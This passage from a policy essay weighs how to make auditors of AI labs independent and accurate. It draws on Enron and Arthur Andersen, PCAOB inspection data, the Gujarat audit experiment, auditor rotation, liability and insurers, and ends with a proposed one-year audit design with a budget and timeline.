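In the first four cases, the company had a large say in who checked it, while in the rest it had little or none. This is the clearest difference between the two groups, and it fits what researchers found in Gujarat.

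The better inspectors also directly examined what could fail. INPO's teams watch people run the plant, and the Accord's engineers examined columns and wiring. The IAEA did badly while it looked only at what Iraq had declared, and better once it could search elsewhere. But direct examination is of limited use if the inspector has a reason to interpret the results generously, as at Brumadinho, where the engineers had good data about the dam.

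Inspections had more effect when someone outside the inspected organization could penalize it for a bad finding. A nuclear plant risked closure, and a Bangladeshi factory risked losing its customers. North Korea could expel its inspectors and survive the consequences, so their accurate finding had much less effect. Silicon Valley Bank doesn't fit this pattern, because its supervisors had independence, access and enforcement powers but still waited too long. The Bangladesh Accord published a deadline for each repair, which made such delays easier to see.

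Publishing inspection results seems to matter less than giving them to people who can act on them. INPO keeps its grades secret but shares them with such people, while a public report may achieve little if no reader has any power over the company. Few people currently have such power over AI labs, so more of the pressure on labs has to come from public reports. Heavy redactions therefore do more harm at a lab than they would at a nuclear plant.

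These conclusions are tentative because the cases were chosen for how they turned out. A weak certificate rarely leads to an inquiry if the dam holds, and an engineer's refusal to sign rarely makes the news if the client then repairs the dam. The three stronger regimes are also a biased sample, since people set up or reformed all of them after a disaster or scandal. Results might have improved somewhat anyway, because the people involved had just been badly frightened.

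Finding the same feature in every failure can also be misleading. Suppose companies choose their own certifier in 95% of private inspections. Then about 95% of the failures would involve a company-chosen certifier, even if the choice made no difference. To learn whether the choice matters, researchers have to compare the failure rates of chosen and assigned inspectors. They made a similar comparison with pollution readings in Gujarat, but nobody has done this for dams or aircraft.

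## Which changes would make auditors of AI labs more independent and more accurate?

Few of the proposed changes for auditors have been properly tested. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, where false passes fell by about four-fifths after industrial plants could no longer choose and pay their auditors and a second team repeated some of the measurements. For most other changes, the evidence comes from financial auditing, whose rules American lawmakers rewrote after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001.

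### Enron and Arthur Andersen

In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million. About $27 million of this was for consulting, according to a 2002 report by a US Senate subcommittee. Andersen had helped design complicated deals that kept losses off Enron's income statement, and Andersen's auditors then had to judge those deals. Most of Enron's directors saw no problem with this, and some thought it useful that Andersen knew Enron so well.

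Andersen had serious doubts about Enron's accounting but went along with it. In March 2001, it took a senior partner, Carl Bass, off the Enron work at Enron's request. Enron's directors said nobody had told them about Bass's removal or Andersen's doubts. A senator asked the former chairman of the board's audit committee whether he had ever known an auditor to admit being too close to management. He said no, and added that auditors "would not last very long if they did that."

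### Who audits the auditors?

Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It inspects the largest audit firms every year, re-examines some of their finished audits and publishes the results. An audit counts as deficient if the auditor signed the opinion without enough evidence for it. The table shows the share of inspected audits that were deficient at the "Big Four" firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). The figures come from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* and Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026).

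| Year of inspection | Deficient audits at the Big Four |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33% in 2025. Inspectors mostly pick audits they consider risky, so these figures don't describe all audits. A deficient audit also doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), an industry body, counted only one restatement of accounts linked to the 312 audits inspected at the six firms. Still, about a quarter of the inspected Big Four audits lacked enough evidence in 2023, two decades after the PCAOB was created.

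The fall to 8% may not be as good as it looks. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, estimates that the rate would have been between 14% and 17% if the earlier improvement had continued at the same pace. He puts the odds of such a large fall happening by chance at 1 in 14,000, so something must have changed. EY, whose rate fell from 28% to 5%, credits $1 billion of spending on technology and staff. But the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had also replaced all but one of its board members and cut its budget. Audit firms can contest draft findings before publication, and the law keeps these disputes secret. The PCAOB's new chair used to work at EY, and Kramer doesn't know whether the chair stepped aside from decisions about the firm.

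Kramer admits that this is speculation, and outsiders can't tell whether the auditors improved or their supervisor became more lenient. A supervisor of AI auditors could largely avoid this problem by publishing how many draft findings it had changed, and at whose request.

The PCAOB also plans to focus its inspections on each firm's system of quality control, with a full rollout in 2028. Its *Supplemental Request for Comment* argues that poor audits often result from weak training, supervision or staffing across a firm. That is plausible, but such inspections are process audits of the auditors, the kind of check that missed PIP's fraud. A supervisor of AI auditors should therefore keep redoing some of the auditors' work.

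### Choosing and paying the auditor

If an outside body assigned the auditor, a lab couldn't choose a lenient one or ask for a critical one to be removed. Results from the Gujarat experiment support this, although it changed several things at once. The lab would have to show its secrets to people it didn't choose, and might lose an auditor who knew its systems well. Assigning auditors at random also requires several competent firms, because if only two can do the work, both know they will soon audit the same lab again.

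Assigning auditors to labs does less good if the lab still pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. Even an auditor whose only clients were six equally large labs would get about 17% of its fees from each, which is above both thresholds.

Koivula and Tlaie propose that labs pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million for the largest. A lab that rents its computers may have little capital spending, so the levy could instead cover all spending on computing.

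A compulsory levy would stop any one lab from controlling its auditors' funding, but whoever sets the levy could still cut it. Listed companies and brokers fund the PCAOB through a compulsory fee, which Canadian Accountant reports was cut by 18.4%, to $306 million. Setting the levy's formula in law would make it harder for labs to lobby each year for a smaller audit budget.

### A second team and new faces

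Repeat checks catch careless work as well as dishonest work. Suppose an auditor reports on 300 of a lab's releases and invents the results for 15. A second team that rechecks 60 at random, the same share as in Gujarat, has about a 97% chance of finding at least one of the false results. Rechecking costs extra money and gives more people access to confidential files. It also works better for checking signatures than for checking judgements about safety.

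If both teams rely on AI to do the checking, the second check may add little. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, point out that systems built on the same model tend to miss the same faults. They give a formula for the chance that two equally good checkers both miss a fault:

chance both miss = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

Suppose two checkers each miss a fault with probability *p*, and their misses have correlation *ρ*. If *p* is 20% and the misses are independent, together they miss only 4% of faults. If *ρ* is 0.5, they miss 12%. Adding more checkers soon stops helping, because at that correlation any number of them is worth at most two independent opinions. These figures come from a mathematical model, not from real audits, but one study that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite found that nine AI judges from seven model families were worth roughly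 two independent votes. The same problem arises if the auditor's AI shares a model with the system under audit. A second team should therefore use a different model and have people repeat the most important checks.

Rotation is meant to stop auditors becoming too friendly with a client or too used to its habits. Since 2002, the United States has required a listed company's lead audit partner to change every five years. The European Union also requires a new audit firm, normally after ten years. *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation* (Florio, 2024) reviewed 128 studies and found that the results depended on the country, the kind of rotation and the research method. Positive and negative findings were roughly balanced until 2015, and positive ones have been slightly more common since.

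Supporters of rotating auditors say that a new auditor sees things the last one missed, and that auditors work harder when they know a successor will review their work. Opponents reply that newcomers miss errors because they don't yet understand the business. Federsel (2024), in *Fresh‐look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, found evidence in Europe that changing the firm brings a fresh look, while changing only the partner may do less. But a new firm also has the most to learn about an AI lab, and what it learns may be out of date within months.

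### Licences, conflicts of interest and liability

Licensing could keep incompetent auditors out if the licensing body knew how to recognise competent ones. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed the literature on auditing AI as part of larger systems. More than half of the documents didn't specify who the auditor was, and about two-thirds of the audits were only concepts or proposals. A licensing body could test applicants on models with planted faults, as researchers have done with AI agents. However, such models are expensive to build, and an exam that is too hard might leave one or two firms with all the work.

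Rules on conflicts of interest deal more directly with what happened at Enron. The 2002 law barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period for people who move between labs and auditors. They also want lead auditors to hold no shares in the lab and other team members to disclose theirs. But many of the best experts own shares in labs, and former staff of private companies often can't sell quickly. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose letting recent lab employees do narrow technical tasks as subcontractors. The lead auditor would still have to understand that work well enough to challenge it.

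Legal liability would make a false report expensive for the auditor, but it is hard to set at the right level. After the Brumadinho dam collapse, the courts moved too slowly to deter much. Arthur Andersen's penalty, however, put the firm out of business. A jury convicted it in 2002 of obstructing justice after staff destroyed Enron documents, and it stopped auditing listed companies that year. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the five largest accounting firms had become four. If only three firms audited AI labs, losing one would be much worse.

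Auditors who fear ruinous penalties may write reports too cautious to be useful. A law could punish auditors who claim to have run a test they didn't run, while protecting those who ran it properly but misjudged the result. It would still need to penalize gross carelessness, or auditors could avoid punishment by checking very little.

### Publishing findings and talking to staff

When Anthropic cut evidence from METR's November report, Anthropic itself decided whether the cuts were justified. Brundage and colleagues want an arbitrator to settle disputed redactions, and auditors to state that any public summary is fair. The arbitrator would be one more person who could leak secrets, and might take weeks to decide while the findings went out of date. Anyone who understands the material well enough to judge it may also have worked for a lab or hope to work for one.

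The disputes over PCAOB findings show that a referee can do harm by working in secret. A referee for AI audits should have a short deadline and publish how many passages each side asked to keep or remove, and how many of those requests succeeded. Readers could then see whether the lab won every time, even if they couldn't read the passages.

Auditors also need to hear from staff directly rather than through managers. In August 2001 the Enron executive Sherron Watkins warned the chairman, Kenneth Lay, of accounting scandals in a letter. The Senate report found that directors heard only about an anonymous employee's concerns, and that the company's lawyers told them nothing needed further investigation. A lab could give staff the names of auditors and let them show those auditors anything relevant without asking permission. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, employees would have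 reason to want this policy in writing.

If employees could send material to auditors, the lab would lose some control over its secrets, and a dishonest employee could use the channel as cover for a leak. A secure system that passed material only to vetted auditors would reduce that risk. It would do less to protect employees from quiet retaliation, such as being passed over for promotion. Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected channel for assessors to report interference, with sanctions for companies that retaliate. If anyone at Andersen had been willing to use such a channel, the doubts about Enron might have come to light sooner.

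### Government inspectors or private ones?

Government inspectors don't depend on labs for business. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared who does the auditing in nine industries, including aircraft certification, medical software and company accounts. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves where the risks were severe and uncertain, the information was sensitive and a few companies dominated the market.

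Stein and colleagues conclude that governments should be directly involved in the most sensitive tests of AI models, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Supervised private firms could handle governance audits, most security audits and simpler black-box tests. A country with an AI industry as large as America's might need hundreds of public staff, with up to a dozen auditors for a single threat such as biological weapons.

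The study describes how industries divide the work but does not measure which division prevents more harm. It counts aviation among the industries with heavy public involvement, yet the American regulator handed most of the certification plans for the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing.

The policy writer Anton Leicht argued in 2026 for private evaluators with government backing. Leicht thinks the US government lacks the necessary experts, and that any agency that builds a team may lose it in a fight over who controls AI policy. Leicht also objects on principle to having government employees inside private companies every day. Private evaluators already know the labs' staff, who might stop talking if officials joined their message channels. This familiarity might also make private evaluators too soft. Leicht accepts that risk but expects evaluators to become tougher once the labs can no longer refuse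 them.

A government that inspects a lab can also have a conflict of interest. If it buys the lab's models for its army, it may not want to delay a release. It therefore seems best for officials to test models for weapons knowledge and for private auditors to check how the company behaves. The government would still need enough experts to notice when the private auditors were wrong.

### What insurers and assurance firms offer

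Insurers that would have to pay for a disaster have a good reason to want accurate audits. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reports that insurers could require audits before covering AI labs or the businesses that depend on them. Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI policy researcher who founded the nonprofit institute AVERI, says many insurers are interested. One of them, the AI Underwriting Company, has donated to AVERI. The company sells insurance and writes standards for AI, so it stands to gain if audits against those standards become normal.

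Insurers have no financial reason to prevent losses beyond what their policies cover. If a policy pays at most $500 million and a disaster costs $1 trillion, the insurer bears 0.05% of the loss. It might study chatbot errors carefully but largely ignore the risk of a pandemic. Koivula and Tlaie also doubt that insurance alone can work for risks that could strike everywhere at once, and want stronger liability laws alongside it.

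Assurance firms have long experience gathering evidence and managing conflicts of interest. Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI assurance, rightly argues that an opinion is only as credible as the people and evidence behind it. But the PCAOB's inspections show that experienced auditors don't always gather enough evidence. In 2025, inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). An assurance firm new to AI would also have to learn a harder subject.

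### Too few auditors, too many secrets

Any of these schemes could fail for lack of skilled auditors. Kahn notes that the labs often make lucrative offers to people with the right mix of skills. Brundage suggests "dream teams" that combine accountants, security testers, academics and staff from AI safety organisations. Leicht considers METR the closest to being able to do the whole job, with Apollo Research moving towards that point.

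A strict waiting period before auditors could work at the lab would stop them from softening a report to win a job there, but it might also discourage people from becoming auditors. Paying auditors during that period would help but add to the cost. The fund could also train people who have never worked at a lab, though they would need time to become useful.

To limit leaks, the lab can keep the model's weights on its own machines and let auditors run approved tools there, but it must not be able to choose the tests. Brundage and colleagues also want labs to promise not to keep or train on test questions without the auditor's consent. Auditors could hide distinctive strings of text in the questions to help them check later whether a model had been trained on those questions.

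Because fixed standards become outdated so quickly, Brundage and colleagues would set fixed goals and let the methods change. For example, a rule might require auditors to find out whether a model gives serious help with biological weapons, without prescribing the questions. A careless auditor could then choose easy questions, so auditors should register their tests before they see any results and explain every later change.

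### A design for one lab for one year

A 0.05% levy on AI infrastructure spending would raise $20 million a year from a lab that spends $40 billion. AVERI planned to spend $13 million on 14 staff over two years, or about $460,000 per person per year. At that rate, a main audit team of 24 and a second team of six would cost about $14 million a year, leaving $6 million for secure rooms, computing, the referee and unexpected investigations. If experts cost $700,000 each, the same 30 people would cost $21 million, which is $1 million more than the levy would raise. The government would pay for its own testers.

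| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| January | The fund draws the lead audit firm at random from licensed firms without serious conflicts, for a three-year term |
| February | The auditors set the scope, register their tests and open a private channel to staff |
| March to November | Six auditors work inside the lab, and their colleagues outside review each major release |
| Before each major release | Government specialists test for weapons knowledge, and the lab waits for their results |
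| Every three months | The second team repeats a random fifth of the record checks and some of the model tests |
| December | The lead auditor signs the report, and the referee has ten working days to settle disputed redactions |

Several of these remedies conflict. Drawing a new firm at random every year would prevent cosy relationships, but each firm would have to leave just as it began to understand the lab. The three-year term is a compromise. Within the team, a third of the people could leave each year. If newcomers need six months to learn the lab, each would spend a sixth of a three-year stay learning, and after the first year two-thirds of the team would always have at least a year's experience. Everyone would be new in the first year, so the fund might start with a few people on shorter terms who had worked at the lab before.

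The six auditors inside the lab gather the evidence, and colleagues who don't share an office with the lab's staff write the conclusions, so that friendships with the staff don't soften the report. Some information will get lost between the two groups, so the six should be able to attach a dissent to the report.

The second team makes the audit more accurate but increases the risk of leaks. To reduce that risk, its members could work only on the lab's premises and see only the files in their sample. They should draw the sample after the lead team has submitted its results. Otherwise, the lead team could take extra care with the files it knew someone would check.

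If there were not enough money or people for the whole design, independent assignment, payment from the fund and repeat checks should stay together, because the Gujarat study tested them as a package. Firm rotation could wait, since its benefits are uncertain and a market with two or three competent auditors has few firms to rotate between. The staff channel costs little and should stay. The lab might object most to waiting for the government's test results, but without that delay it could release a model before anyone outside knew it was dangerous.
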